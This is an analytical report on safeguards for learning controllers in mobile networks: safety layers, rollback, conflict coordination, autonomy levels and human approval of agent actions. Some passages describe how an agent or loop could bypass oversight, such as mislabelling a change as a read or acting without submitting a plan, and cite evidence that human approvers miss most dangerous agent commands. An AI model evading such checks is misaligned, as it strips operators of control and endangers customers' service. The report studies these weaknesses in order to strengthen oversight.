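In *SafeSlice*, Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) built a controller that checks the predicted effect of each action on latency, the delay that users experience. They simulated a base station with slices for video, voice and virtual-reality (VR) gaming, using recorded traffic from two games for the VR slice. The controller divides the bandwidth among the slices every 100 milliseconds.

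Half of its reward is for using little bandwidth and half for low latency. The latency part follows an S-shaped curve that falls steeply around each slice's limit, to discourage high latency over the long run. A separate safety layer handles the limit in each 100-millisecond window:

1. The controller proposes a division of bandwidth.
2. A cost predictor estimates the average latency of each slice's users in the coming window. Its inputs are each slice's share of recent traffic, the proposed action and the latency observed after the previous action.
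3. If every estimate is within its slice's limit, the proposed action goes ahead.
4. If not, the layer finds the divisions that the predictor rates as safe and uses the one closest to the proposal.

The last step is a projection. With a for the proposed action, a′ for its replacement, s for the network's state, Ĉᵢ for the predicted latency of slice i and ωᵢ for its limit, the layer will

minimise ½ ‖a′ − a‖² subject to Ĉᵢ(s, a′) ≤ ωᵢ for every slice i

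Suppose the controller proposes 50 per cent of bandwidth for video, 20 for voice and 30 for VR, and the predictor forecasts VR latency above its limit. Two alternatives pass: 45, 15 and 40, or 40, 20 and 40. The first is √(5² + 5² + 10²), about 12.2, away from the proposal, and the second is √(10² + 0² + 10²), about 14.1. The layer chooses the first, which takes a quarter of the voice slice's bandwidth. Nagib and colleagues use the closest action to keep efficiency close to that of the original, but distance doesn't measure which customers are worse off.

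The researchers trained the predictor, a large set of decision trees, on simulated combinations of traffic and bandwidth. They trained the controllers with a VR latency limit of 10 milliseconds, then tested them with familiar and unfamiliar traffic and with limits of 10 and 5 milliseconds. They compared SafeSlice with a controller that had the same reward but no safety layer, and with one trained by a Lagrangian method.

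Compared with the baseline controllers, SafeSlice reduced average latency by up to 83.23 per cent, breaches in single windows by up to 93.24 per cent and bandwidth use by up to 22.13 per cent. The bandwidth saving must be relative to the Lagrangian controller, because the controller without a safety layer used the least bandwidth. That controller broke the long-run latency limit in all four kinds of test, even though its reward included a latency term. The Lagrangian controller kept breaches low only in conditions similar to those it was trained in.

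### When the predictor is wrong

If the predictor underestimates latency, the layer lets a harmful action through. If it overestimates, the layer replaces a harmless action, perhaps with one that uses more bandwidth. On test data with average latencies from 0 to 50 milliseconds, the predictor's typical error (root-mean-square error) was 4.42, nearly as large as the stricter VR limit of 5 milliseconds. SafeSlice did worse at keeping to that limit, and Nagib and colleagues suggest prediction errors may be the reason.

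The paper also reports that SafeSlice performed almost as well as a version with a perfect predictor. This may be because the predictor's largest errors came at high latencies, where an error of a few milliseconds would not change the decision.

A safety margin would reduce the number of harmful actions that pass, but it could also block many acceptable ones. If the errors followed a bell curve with the reported spread, the layer would need a margin of about 7.3 milliseconds for 95 per cent confidence in each decision. It could then accept only actions with a predicted latency below 2.7 milliseconds under a 10-millisecond limit, and none under a 5-millisecond limit. Nagib and colleagues' procedure does not specify what to do when no action passes, which could happen in a badly overloaded cell.

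Hussain and colleagues, from Koç University and the Turkish operator Turkcell, designed a controller with both a margin and a fallback. It divides 24 blocks of radio capacity between broadband and a slice for urgent traffic. Every 10 milliseconds, a safety layer checks whether each urgent user will get the required data rate. For this check, it raises predicted demand by a margin based on recent underestimates and lowers the predicted channel strength, to about 65 per cent of its value when 12 blocks are reserved for urgent traffic.

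If a user fails the check, the layer moves as few blocks as possible from broadband, up to two. If two are not enough, it still makes the transfer that helps most. The network therefore always has an allocation to use, but the service requirement is not an absolute limit. Even when an allocation passes the check, the researchers' proof allows a chance of up to 10.1 per cent that a given user gets less than the required rate, and it assumes their model of prediction errors is right.

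In simulation, urgent packets missed their deadlines 1.35 per cent of the time with this controller, 3.73 per cent with the fixed scheduler and 4.22 per cent with an adapted version of SafeSlice. This is weak evidence against the original SafeSlice, because Hussain and colleagues changed its scheduler and traffic, and their copy of its predictor did not meet all the original accuracy criteria. But the fixed scheduler did better than the adapted SafeSlice, which shows why operators should compare any learned safety layer with a simple rule on their own traffic.

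Another experiment shows that a controller can stay within its permitted actions and still fail to protect service. *FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) simulated controllers that could add or remove resources, switch schedulers or do nothing. In 150,000 decisions, 16.79 per cent of the proposed actions were prohibited, and a runtime check stopped all of them. When the network started in a risky state, it recovered within ten steps in 90.56 per cent of cases. A fixed rule achieved 97.57 per cent, but it had the advantage of matching the simulator's own model.

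### Staged rollout

An operator can also test a change with a staged rollout, in which engineers apply a new model or setting to a small group of cells and leave similar cells unchanged for comparison. If dropped calls, data rates and other measurements stay within the limits through the busy hours, the engineers extend the change to a larger group. This limits how many users an unexpected fault can affect before somebody notices it.

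A small first stage will usually miss rare faults. If a change causes a fault in one cell in 200, a trial on 20 cells has only about a 10 per cent chance of including an affected cell. With 200 cells, the chance is about 63 per cent.

Ong and colleagues' objections to small trials apply here too. Nearby cells may easily have room for the phones from 20 sleeping cells, but not if the nearby cells go to sleep as well. If the controller keeps learning, the operator would need to freeze its policy during the rollout and repeat the rollout for each new version.

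### Rollback and fallback

Automatic rollback limits how long a bad change lasts. The software saves the current configuration before each change, then monitors the measurements and restores the saved version if they cross a threshold. O-RAN SC's *Requirements for the Non-RT RIC project* calls for such a fallback on the slower RIC, to prevent a drastic fall or swing in performance.

In the 5,000-user outage example, a rollback that restored service in six minutes would reduce the loss from 5,000 user-hours to 500. If rollback failed in one outage out of 20, and that outage lasted the full hour, the average loss would be 0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 5,000, or 725 user-hours. The rare failures would account for about a third of that average. An approver who relies on rollback to meet an impact limit therefore needs to know how often rollback fails.

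Restoring the old settings may not be enough if the controller stays in control, because a controller with a fixed policy may encounter the same conditions and repeat the action. The rollback should therefore also block that action or hand control to something else, such as a simple rule.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (2022) tests a switch from a learning controller to a rule-based policy when a predictor estimates that the controller's next action is likely to break the service agreement. The switch cut breaches from as much as 15 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the rule used more resources. If many slices switched to such a rule at the same time, they could need more capacity than the network has.

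Restoring a known configuration is safe only if it suits current conditions. Sleep settings saved at four in the morning could overload the network at eight, when traffic is heavier, which is another reason to make waking every cell the fallback.

### When a change cuts off its own remedy

Suppose a controller changes a setting on the microwave link to a remote base station and the link fails. The management system still has the old configuration, but its rollback command can't reach the site. Thousands of people may have no service until an engineer drives there.

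With a timer, equipment at a remote site can reverse a change that breaks its management link. The equipment applies the change provisionally and restores the old settings unless it receives a confirmation over that link within, say, five minutes. A second management link over another route can also help, provided the controller cannot change both.

A fault that calls for a rollback can also stop the measurements that should trigger it. A base station that has lost its link can't send its count of dropped calls, and badly written software could read the missing figure as zero. The software should treat missing data as a breach of the rollback threshold.

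Restoring the settings does not always restore service. In AT&T's US outage of February 2024, the company took close to two hours to reverse the faulty change but at least 12 hours to restore full service, because the many devices trying to register again overwhelmed the system, according to the regulator's findings reported in Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*.

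## Several controllers on one network

An operator that approves a limit for each controller separately has not limited what the controllers do together. If each may cost customers up to 500 user-hours of service a month, ten controllers could cost them 5,000 without any controller exceeding its limit. Interactions can add to this. When two controllers take actions a₁ and a₂, the total harm is

H(a₁, a₂) = h₁(a₁) + h₂(a₂) + h₁₂(a₁, a₂)

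where h₁ and h₂ are the harm that each action does alone and h₁₂ is the extra harm from the combination. Engineers who test each controller with the other switched off measure h₁ and h₂ but learn nothing about h₁₂. For example, one controller may put a cell to sleep while another halves the power of the neighbour that should cover for it. Either action alone may disconnect nobody, but together they can leave a gap in coverage.

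Testing the combinations soon becomes impractical. Ten controllers make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, before anyone counts groups of three or more.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance has a separate specification on conflicts between xApps. It divides them into three types, which Cinemre and colleagues illustrate with radio examples:

- **Direct conflict:** two controllers set the same parameter to incompatible values. One raises a cell's transmit power while another lowers it.
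- **Indirect conflict:** two controllers set different parameters that affect the same measured result. One changes a handover offset to balance load, while another changes an antenna's tilt to add capacity. Both move the boundary at which phones change cells.
- **Implicit conflict:** two controllers have different goals and different parameters, but interfere through a link that nobody modelled. One switches off radio units to save energy, while another needs capacity for a slice with heavy traffic.

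Software can catch a direct conflict by comparing requests. To catch an indirect one, it needs a record of which parameters affect which results. An implicit conflict may show up only in measurements, after service has degraded.

### A cell that keeps waking up

Suppose a capacity cell and a coverage cell have equal capacity. At two in the morning, the capacity cell has a load of 12 per cent, from 60 phones, and the coverage cell has a load of 50 per cent. A sleep controller may switch off the capacity cell if that cell's load is below 20 per cent and the coverage cell's load will stay at or below 70 per cent. A load balancer may wake the capacity cell when the coverage cell's load exceeds 60 per cent. Each controller may act once every 15 minutes, and no action may move more than 100 phones.

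1. The sleep controller switches off the capacity cell. Its 60 phones move to the coverage cell, whose load rises to 62 per cent.
2. The load balancer wakes the capacity cell and moves the 60 phones back, so the loads return to 12 and 50 per cent.
3. After its 15-minute wait, the sleep controller switches the cell off again.

By seven o'clock the two controllers can make 40 changes and cause 2,400 handovers. If one handover in 200 fails, 12 connections drop. Without the balancer, the sleep controller would move 60 phones once and leave the cell asleep. Yet each of the 40 changes is permitted and stays within the 100-phone limit.

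A check that compares only simultaneous requests would miss this conflict, because the changes are minutes apart. Such conflicts are more likely than simultaneous ones, according to ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025), which reissues a 3GPP specification.

Lowering the sleep controller's limit from 70 to 60 per cent would end the cycle, because switching off the cell would push the load to 62 per cent, above the new limit. But whoever approved that limit would have to know the balancer's threshold and revisit the limit whenever the threshold changed.

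### Scheduling xApps to avoid conflict

Cinemre and colleagues simulated four radio units serving 16 moving users. One xApp set the transmit power on each block of radio capacity, and another assigned the blocks to users. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train each xApp separately, over 100,000 episodes, to send as much data as possible. While training one xApp, they divided the resource controlled by the other equally.

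Running both xApps without coordination reduced performance in every scenario, even though they had the same goal. The loss was 5 per cent with light traffic and slow users, and 16 per cent with heavy traffic and fast users. The power xApp could assign power to a block that no user had, or the other xApp could give a user many blocks with little power.

The researchers considered it unrealistic to retrain the xApps together, since xApps can come from different suppliers and nobody may modify them after validation. Instead, they trained a scheduler, itself an RL controller, to choose which xApps run for the next second. It bases the choice on the users' average speed, the average traffic and the data rate achieved.

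In one version, the scheduler could activate either xApp or both, and an inactive xApp's last settings stayed in place. This version did better than the uncoordinated pair but worse than one xApp running alone. In the other version, the scheduler could also use two simple baseline xApps, and it chose one xApp for power and one for blocks. This version achieved the highest total data rate, ahead of either trained xApp alone, though the researchers don't give the gain as a percentage.

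The baselines probably helped because each xApp was trained while the other resource was divided equally. The scheduler could recreate those conditions with the larger pool, but with the smaller one it had to pair an active xApp with settings the other xApp had left behind.

The experiment covers one conflict in one small simulated network, and the researchers did not compare the scheduler with a priority order or a coordinator. They measured the total data rate, not the rate of the worst-served user. An operator would also have to approve the scheduler as another learning controller, and probably retrain it when adding xApps or changing the goal.

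### Fixed priorities and checks on each change

The O-RAN specification also sets out methods for detecting, resolving and avoiding conflicts. In addition, O-RAN gives the slower RIC an orchestration service that should keep several applications from managing the same parameters or results. Cinemre and colleagues describe a research design for the faster RIC that resolves conflicts by priority:

1. Engineers list the parameters that affect each other in the same area, or software learns these groups from data.
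2. When an xApp sends a control message, a detection module compares it with the settings already allowed in each group.
3. If they conflict, a resolution module keeps the configuration from one xApp and rejects the others.

A fixed ranking of the controllers would stop the sleeping cell from waking repeatedly. If load balancing ranks higher, the cell stays on all night and saves no energy. If energy saving ranks higher, the cell stays asleep and the coverage cell runs at 62 per cent. A fixed ranking is easy to approve and audit, but it gives the same controller priority whether the network is quiet or close to overload. It also does not resolve conflicts that the detection module misses.

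A coordinator can instead test each change before allowing it. COMIX, another research system in the same review, tries xApps' proposed actions on a digital twin (a software model of the network) and scores them on a measure such as fairness, data rate or power use. Cinemre and colleagues object that these tests could take too long for the faster RIC and are only as accurate as the twin.

| Method | What it decides | What people must set | Main weakness |
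|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Whose change stands | The ranking | Ignores current conditions |
| Learned scheduler | Which controllers run next | The reward and the pool of controllers | Does not check individual changes |
| Coordinator | Whether each change goes ahead | The test and its limits | Needs a fast, accurate prediction of the combined effect |

A coordinator has time to run such a test when loops act every few minutes. An operator could also combine the methods, for example by having a coordinator enforce limits and using a ranking to settle the remaining conflicts.

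### How 3GPP coordinates overlapping loops

3GPP's specification covers closed control loops, whether or not they learn. It compares three ways to coordinate them. Loops can negotiate directly with each other, but this may require too many messages. A central coordinator can carry out every change itself, but this concentrates too much responsibility in the coordinator. 3GPP recommends a coordinator that checks plans while each loop carries out its own changes.

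The specification has separate procedures for different conflicts. Together, they work roughly as follows:

1. Each loop registers its scopes: where it measures, which settings it changes and where it expects effects.
2. The coordinator looks for overlaps and records any potential conflict. If an overlap harms service, it records an actual conflict and assigns new scopes.
3. The coordinator can set an order in which loops run. Handover optimisation might follow energy saving, for example, so that it works with the cells still on.
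4. Before acting, a loop submits its plan. The coordinator compares it with other loops' plans and with changes already made, then accepts it, rejects it or narrows the range of a setting.
5. The loop carries out an accepted plan. The coordinator tells it how much change the loops that acted earlier can tolerate, and it monitors for breaches.
6. If a breach occurs, the coordinator asks the loops how useful each value of the disputed setting is to them and calculates a compromise.

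A load balancer and a loop that prevents failed handovers may require different values for the same handover offset. ETSI suggests choosing a compromise with the Nash social welfare function, which selects the value with the highest product of the loops' scores.

| Offset | Load balancer's score | Handover loop's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 dB | 90 | 20 | 1,800 |
| 0 dB | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
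| +2 dB | 10 | 90 | 900 |

The coordinator chooses 0 dB. But if the load balancer gave scores of 90, 1 and 1, the products would be 1,800, 60 and 90, and the coordinator would choose −2 dB. The procedure does not include a check of the scores, so a supplier can design its controller to calculate them in its own favour. Each loop also rates its overall interest in the setting, but the specification gives no formula for combining the two ratings.

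A loop's action can affect more of the network than predicted. In ETSI's example, a loop changes cell A and is predicted to affect cells A to D, but cells E and F change too. To find such effects, the loop announces its action and a deadline for feedback. Affected loops then score the action from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (very good). The coordinator can combine the scores in a weighted average and propose reversing the action. With equal weights, five scores of 9 and one of 0 average 7.5, which hides the fact that one loop scored the action as unacceptable. The procedure is also incomplete. According to the specification, the data models for the announcement and the scores need extending.

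The recommended design works only if each loop follows the coordinator's decisions. A faulty loop with write access can change the network without submitting a plan, so an operator that needs to block such changes has to add a runtime check between the loops and the network. That check could also cap the total number of users at risk from all changes in progress, which the 3GPP procedures do not do.

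The text on overlapping scopes is recent. Nokia's *Pseudo-CR on CCL Scope conflicts Coordination NRM* (2025), submitted to a 3GPP meeting in August 2025, proposed a record of the loops in a conflict, the scope they share and whether the conflict is potential or actual. 3GPP's working group submitted the specification for approval in September, according to 3GPP's *Presentation of Specification to TSG* (2025), and ETSI published it in October with Nokia's record in it. The published coordinator also has fields that Nokia's version lacked, for conflicts over timing and measured results. All of the specification's listed requirements on handling conflicts use "should", which marks a recommendation in 3GPP's drafting rules.

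### Who decides whose service gives way

ETSI gives each loop a priority from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest. Another rule favours the loop that misses its target by the larger percentage. A loop that should provide 200 megabits per second but provides only 100 misses its target by 50 per cent.

The two rules can conflict. Suppose the load balancer has priority 7 and the sleep controller priority 3. The coverage cell is at 62 per cent load against a target of 60, a breach of about 3 per cent. The site is drawing 14 kilowatts against a target of 10, a breach of 40 per cent. The priority order would keep the capacity cell on, but the breach rule would switch it off. The specification does not define which rule takes precedence.

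The percentage by which a service misses its target is also a poor measure of how serious the breach is. If 98.9 per cent of emergency calls connect at the first attempt, against a target of 99.9, the breach is about 1 per cent. Under the breach rule, the emergency-call loop would lose to the broadband loop, which has a breach of 50 per cent. Whoever sets the targets therefore influences which customers get worse service, perhaps without realising it.

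The priority has no default value, so a "management service consumer" has to set it. Under the specification, this can be a person working through a management tool, or another piece of software. The specification doesn't name a job role for this task, require a person to approve the ranking, or list services that must come first. Nokia's proposal has the same writable priority field. Cinemre and colleagues' account of O-RAN states that xApps should serve the operator's stated goals, but doesn't identify who ranks one xApp above another.

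In effect, the authority belongs to whoever has permission to write the priority field. That person may be a network engineer at the operator, or a supplier's engineer who installs the coordinator. An operator that wants to make the decision itself has to restrict that permission and approve the ranking and the targets together.

If a loop has consistently made good decisions about large changes, the coordinator can also add it to a list of trusted loops, which ETSI defines as loops whose actions need no further check. ETSI sets no minimum number of good decisions. The list is read-only for management service consumers, so the coordinator makes the entries. ETSI allows the coordinator itself to be an AI model, so software can decide that a controller no longer needs supervision unless the operator adds its own rule.

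## Approving one action, a class of actions or a limit

ETSI's coordinator can exempt a control loop from further checks based on the loop's past decisions. An operator that wants people to make that kind of decision must first settle what they will approve. It has four options for a controller that puts cells to sleep.

| What a person approves | Example | What the approver has to judge |
|---|---|---|
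| A single action | Put cell 12 to sleep now | The network at this moment |
| A class of actions | Put cells 12, 15 and 31 to sleep between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. while the coverage cell is under 40 per cent load | Every state in which the rule allows the action |
| A model or its update | Let version 4 of the trained policy choose among those actions | How the policy behaves in tests, and in conditions the tests left out |
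| A limit | Put no more than 500 users at risk at once | How much harm to service is acceptable |

Approval of a single action covers one change, while approval of a class of actions or a limit stays in force until someone withdraws it, and can apply to models that did not exist when the approver signed. Approval of a model should end when the next version arrives, because test results for version 4 may not hold for version 5. If a controller keeps learning on the live network, every update is a new version, so an operator that approves it once has in effect approved all its later versions.

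People don't have time to approve individual actions in control loops that run in milliseconds to seconds. An xApp that acts every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 decisions a day. A person who took 30 seconds over each would need 7,200 hours to review one day's decisions, and each answer would arrive 300 cycles late. In these loops, people can therefore approve only models, limits and classes of actions, and software has to apply those approvals to each action.

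Slower loops leave enough time for a person to review a single decision, but they often produce too many decisions to review one by one. An rApp that reconsiders a cell every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day for that cell, which one engineer could review. Across 5,000 cells, it makes 480,000 decisions a day.

### What an autonomy level measures

TM Forum, an association of telecoms operators and suppliers, grades networks from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). 3GPP has its own scale. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) and ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), a reissue of the 3GPP text, show that both scales divide tasks between people and software in the same way.

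| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | Software | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | Software | Software | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Both |
| 5 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

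Awareness means collecting and preparing measurements. Intent means turning a goal, such as lower energy use, into rules for the other tasks, and reporting whether the network met that goal.

A level can apply to one kind of work, so an operator may be at Level 4 for cell sleep and Level 2 for coverage. In the method described by ETSI (2025), the assessor chooses the work to grade, matches its steps to 3GPP's standard tasks, and checks how much of each task people and software do against the level definitions. In ETSI's Level 2 example, software finds a coverage problem and identifies its cause, people choose the remedy, and software carries it out. The assessor does not have to ask who approved the rules that the software follows.

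One operator's engineers might spend a month choosing 40 cells that a controller may put to sleep, and cap the number of users at risk. Another operator might install the same controller with the supplier's default settings, which nobody there has read. Both operators get the same autonomy level if they divide tasks between people and software in the same way.

A low level does not guarantee that a person approves each action either. TM Forum describes Level 3 as relying on human oversight, but under 3GPP's definition a Level 3 system can already run a closed loop and make some decisions itself, following rules that people wrote. ETSI says that at every level, a decision reviewed by a person overrides a conflicting one by the system. This rule does not require a person to review any decisions. 3GPP's *7.3.2 Generic autonomous network level* makes supervision of the system's fault-management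 actions explicitly optional at Level 5.

Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, makes a similar point in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*: "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." He wants operators to be able to show which agent acted, what it changed and whether it had permission. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72 per cent of operators believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14 per cent could produce evidence for it. TM Forum has launched a certification scheme to close this gap, so it has an interest in the finding. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, only 6 per cent of operators put themselves at Level 4.

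Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, use a definition of autonomy that includes approval. They describe each level k of a language-model agent's authority as

A_k = (T_read, T_write, G)

where T_read is the set of tools the agent can use to look things up, T_write the set it can use to make changes, and G the set of checks it cannot bypass. An agent might be able to read alarms and cell loads and change handover thresholds, but only after a policy check and an engineer's approval. Removing the approval would put the agent at a different level, even if it used the same tools for the same work. The definition still leaves the operator to decide who the engineer is.

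### Scoring each action

An operator can try to match the amount of checking to the risk of each action. Ravi Kant Sharma, an engineer at the Swedish network equipment maker Ericsson, proposes a way to do this in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (July 2026). In the proposal, software intercepts each action, scores it on six dimensions and multiplies each score by a weight.

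Sharma's main example is an energy-saving rApp that would switch off a cell with no traffic, even though the cell provides the only emergency coverage in its area.

| Dimension | Scale | Score | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 (one element) to 4 (whole network) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action | 0 (read) to 4 (shut down) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Service affected | 1 (machine-type devices) to 4 (emergency) | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
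| Controller's autonomy | 0 (advisory) to 2 (autonomous) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 (immediate) to 2 (irreversible) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recent pattern | 0 (normal) to 2 (reversals or a burst) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The total decides which check the action has to pass.

| Total | Level | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Low | None; the software carries out the action and logs it |
| 5 to below 9 | Medium | The action has to stay within the operator's bounds |
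| 9 to below 13 | High | One independent validator has to agree |
| 13 or more | Critical | Two of three validators have to agree by default, or all of them if the action affects emergency services |

A validator is also software, such as a second model or a set of rules, so the check happens at runtime at every level. People approve the weights, thresholds and bounds beforehand, but normally no person approves the action itself. The framework brings in the operator's staff when it blocks or escalates something.

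The management system classifies each action itself, so a faulty or hostile agent can't avoid the checks by labelling a change as a read. A controller also can't validate its own output.

### One point below critical

Sharma writes that the sleep command's total exceeds the critical threshold. In fact it is exactly on it:

1 + 3 + (4 × 1.5) + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13

The command therefore goes to three validators. A rule-based validator accepts it because the cell has no load. A learned model rejects it because no other cell provides emergency coverage there. A constraint checker also rejects it because switching off the cell would break the minimum-coverage requirement. The framework blocks the command.

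A score one point lower would leave the decision to a single validator. If that were the rule-based validator, the cell would go to sleep and the area would lose its emergency coverage.

An engineer could lower the total to 12 by describing the controller as "supervised" instead of "autonomous", or by classing cell sleep as immediately reversible. Lowering the weight on the service affected from 1.5 to 1.25 would have the same effect. The cell would still be just as important to someone calling an ambulance.

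The problem is greater on a network without slices. The framework gives every cell on such a network a service score of 2, the score for broadband, so the total is 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1, or 10. The only cell on a mountain road would get a single validator, even though people there depend on it for emergency calls.

This can happen because the framework adds the scores, so a low score on one dimension offsets a high score on another. A hard rule against switching off the last cell with emergency coverage would apply whatever the total score. Sharma includes such rules in the medium-level bounds check, but the procedures for high and critical actions do not repeat that check. An operator using the framework should apply its hard rules at every level.

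### Missing bounds and missing validators

If nobody has defined bounds for a setting, the medium-level check passes the action and adds a note to the log. Suppose an autonomous controller changes the tilt of one antenna that serves broadband customers. The action scores 7 (1 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 0), which is medium. If the operator's engineers forgot to define bounds for tilt, the controller can choose any value. A permitted action set, by contrast, blocks any action that nobody has listed.

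The faster RIC has no time to consult validators, so Sharma proposes that it check only bounds. It sends any action that falls outside those bounds or matches nothing on its approved list to the slower RIC for the full procedure. That procedure lets a medium-level action pass if the setting it changes has no bounds.

The paper's instructions for missing validators are inconsistent. In one passage, the system must escalate high and critical actions if no validators are available. In another, a high-level action falls back to the bounds check if there are too few sufficiently different validators, and the paper's list of limitations also describes falling back to lower levels of checking. For critical actions, the system blocks and escalates if no validator responds, but uses single validation if too few do. In the sleep example, if only the rule-based validator answered in time, its agreement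 would be enough to switch off the cell.

The score for recent pattern would also miss some conflicts between controllers, because Sharma's algorithm checks each controller's history separately for reversals. When a sleep controller repeatedly switches a cell off and a load balancer switches it back on, neither reverses its own decisions. The algorithm might detect that each acts often, which adds 1.5 points, but not that they are reversing each other's decisions.

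Sharma has not tested the framework on a network or in a simulation, so its weights and thresholds have no experimental support yet. Sharma says it needs measurements of speed and of how many valid actions it would block. The framework's main contribution is a clear list of what an operator might consider when deciding how closely to check an action.

### Does approval put a person in control?

An operator could have an engineer approve each critical action instead of sending it to three validators. This puts a person in control only if the engineer has time to consider the action, information about its likely effects, the competence to judge them and the freedom to refuse.

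Some of the most direct recent evidence on approving individual actions comes from software development, where language-model agents ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that people approve carelessly.

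Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, with no risk that the command would run. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An engineer approving one network change a minute would reach 50 in less than an hour.

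Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects. Network engineers with customers to protect might do better.

Lack of time or fatigue can explain only part of the result, because the testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands or may have cared little about a test system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, may also have contributed, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

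**Information.** An engineer who sees only "cell 12, load zero" has the same reason to approve the command as Sharma's rule-based validator. To refuse it, the engineer needs to know that no other cell covers the area, or that the neighbouring cell is about to enter sleep mode. If a language-model agent writes the request, the engineer may also depend on the agent's description of the network. Bilal and colleagues list incorrect diagnoses and outdated evidence among the ways such agents fail. A separate system should therefore supply the coverage map and current measurements.

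Someone who knows the facts may still lack the competence to predict what an action will do. An experienced radio engineer can probably judge whether an antenna tilt is sensible, but would find it much harder to predict the delay for virtual-reality users if their slice gets 35 per cent of the bandwidth instead of 40. A neural network that outputs only the bandwidth split gives the engineer no reasons to examine. Approving a new version of the neural network takes different skills, such as judging whether its tests covered enough conditions.

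3GPP gives a person's reviewed decision priority over the system's, and the EU AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems. But an engineer may have little practical freedom to refuse an action if managers expect a fixed energy saving every night, or if the software goes ahead when nobody answers within a minute. The engineer's authority to refuse also depends on their role and on whether a change board has already accepted the action.

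When any of these conditions fails, the operator can name someone to hold responsible, but that person may have had little control over the outcome. An operator can use Anthropic's method to test whether its approvers refuse harmful actions. It would insert proposals that engineers know to be harmful, make sure the software can't carry them out, and count the refusals.

There is little evidence of this kind for network operations. Bilal and colleagues reviewed research up to late August 2026 on language-model agents that operate networks and computer systems. They found 28 works that directly evaluated such agents or their components, but none was mainly a long-term study of the people working with them. Thirteen described operational systems, but none of those tested the whole sequence in which an agent proposes a change, an independent check verifies it, the software carries it out and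 the system can reverse it. Such work may exist outside the review's findings, because the researchers did not screen each paper twice independently and companies may have unpublished results.

### Approval when it is rare and well informed

Supporters of human approval can reply that people do badly with hundreds of routine requests but would do better with a few important ones. Some of Anthropic's results support this. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run individual commands. A plan explains what the agent intends to do, which gives the user more to disagree with. But users may often reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39 per cent does not measure how well they spot danger.

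The experiment also shows how little routine approval can add to a good automatic check. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5 per cent. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have raised the number blocked to 943. Anthropic did not test showing people only the doubtful commands, with an explanation of the risk. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

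For the rApp with 480,000 decisions a day, a runtime check that referred one in 50,000 to a person would produce about ten requests a day. An engineer could spend 20 minutes on each, enough to look at the coverage map, check the neighbouring cells and ask a colleague, and finish them all in a little over three hours. TelecomTV reports that the winning entry at a TM Forum hackathon used a similar arrangement in a simulated telecoms network, stopping automatic operations that broke preset limits and referring the decision to a person.

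The engineer can refuse only the actions that the software refers. If the operator refers only critical actions and a scoring error gives a dangerous command 12 instead of 13, no person will see that command. Approving the threshold therefore matters more than approving any single action. It is also easier to prepare properly, because nobody is waiting for an answer and engineers can test the threshold on records of past traffic.

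A mistake in a threshold affects every action the software checks against it, while a mistaken approval of one sleep command affects one cell. Sharma recommends first running the framework in a mode that only logs its decisions. After a month, the approver would know how many actions the framework would have blocked or escalated. To find out how many harmful actions it would have let through, engineers would also have to check how the controller's actions affected customers' service that month.

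## Who approves inside suppliers and operators

People at the supplier and the operator settle most of what a controller can do before it puts its first cell to sleep on a live network. For example, the threshold for sending a sleep command to an engineer may have come with the software. The supplier and the operator may make these decisions separately, with nobody reviewing the combined result.

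### From the supplier's design to the operations centre

Public documents cover parts of this chain. *RLOps* (2021), by Li, Thomas and colleagues at the University of Bristol, the British operator BT and two other companies, sets out how to design, test and release RL controllers for O-RAN networks. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, covers how the operator Rogers managed network changes before and after a national outage. Neither follows a sleep controller from supplier to operator, so some links in the chain below are inferences.

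A supplier's designers put the controller's task into a form that reinforcement learning can handle. Li and colleagues make this the first step, which includes choosing the number of controllers, how to represent their actions and what to reward. For cell sleep, these choices determine whether the controller can switch off a whole district in one step or only one radio unit at a time.

The reward also sets how heavily poor service counts against power savings. Under Liang and colleagues' weight of 5, a 40 per cent cut in power offset poor service for 8 per cent of users. A weight of 10 would lower that share to 4 per cent, and a weight of 3 would raise it to about 13 per cent. Li and colleagues place such choices in the design stage. A commercial supplier whose product has many buyers probably makes them without consulting each operator, though this is an inference.

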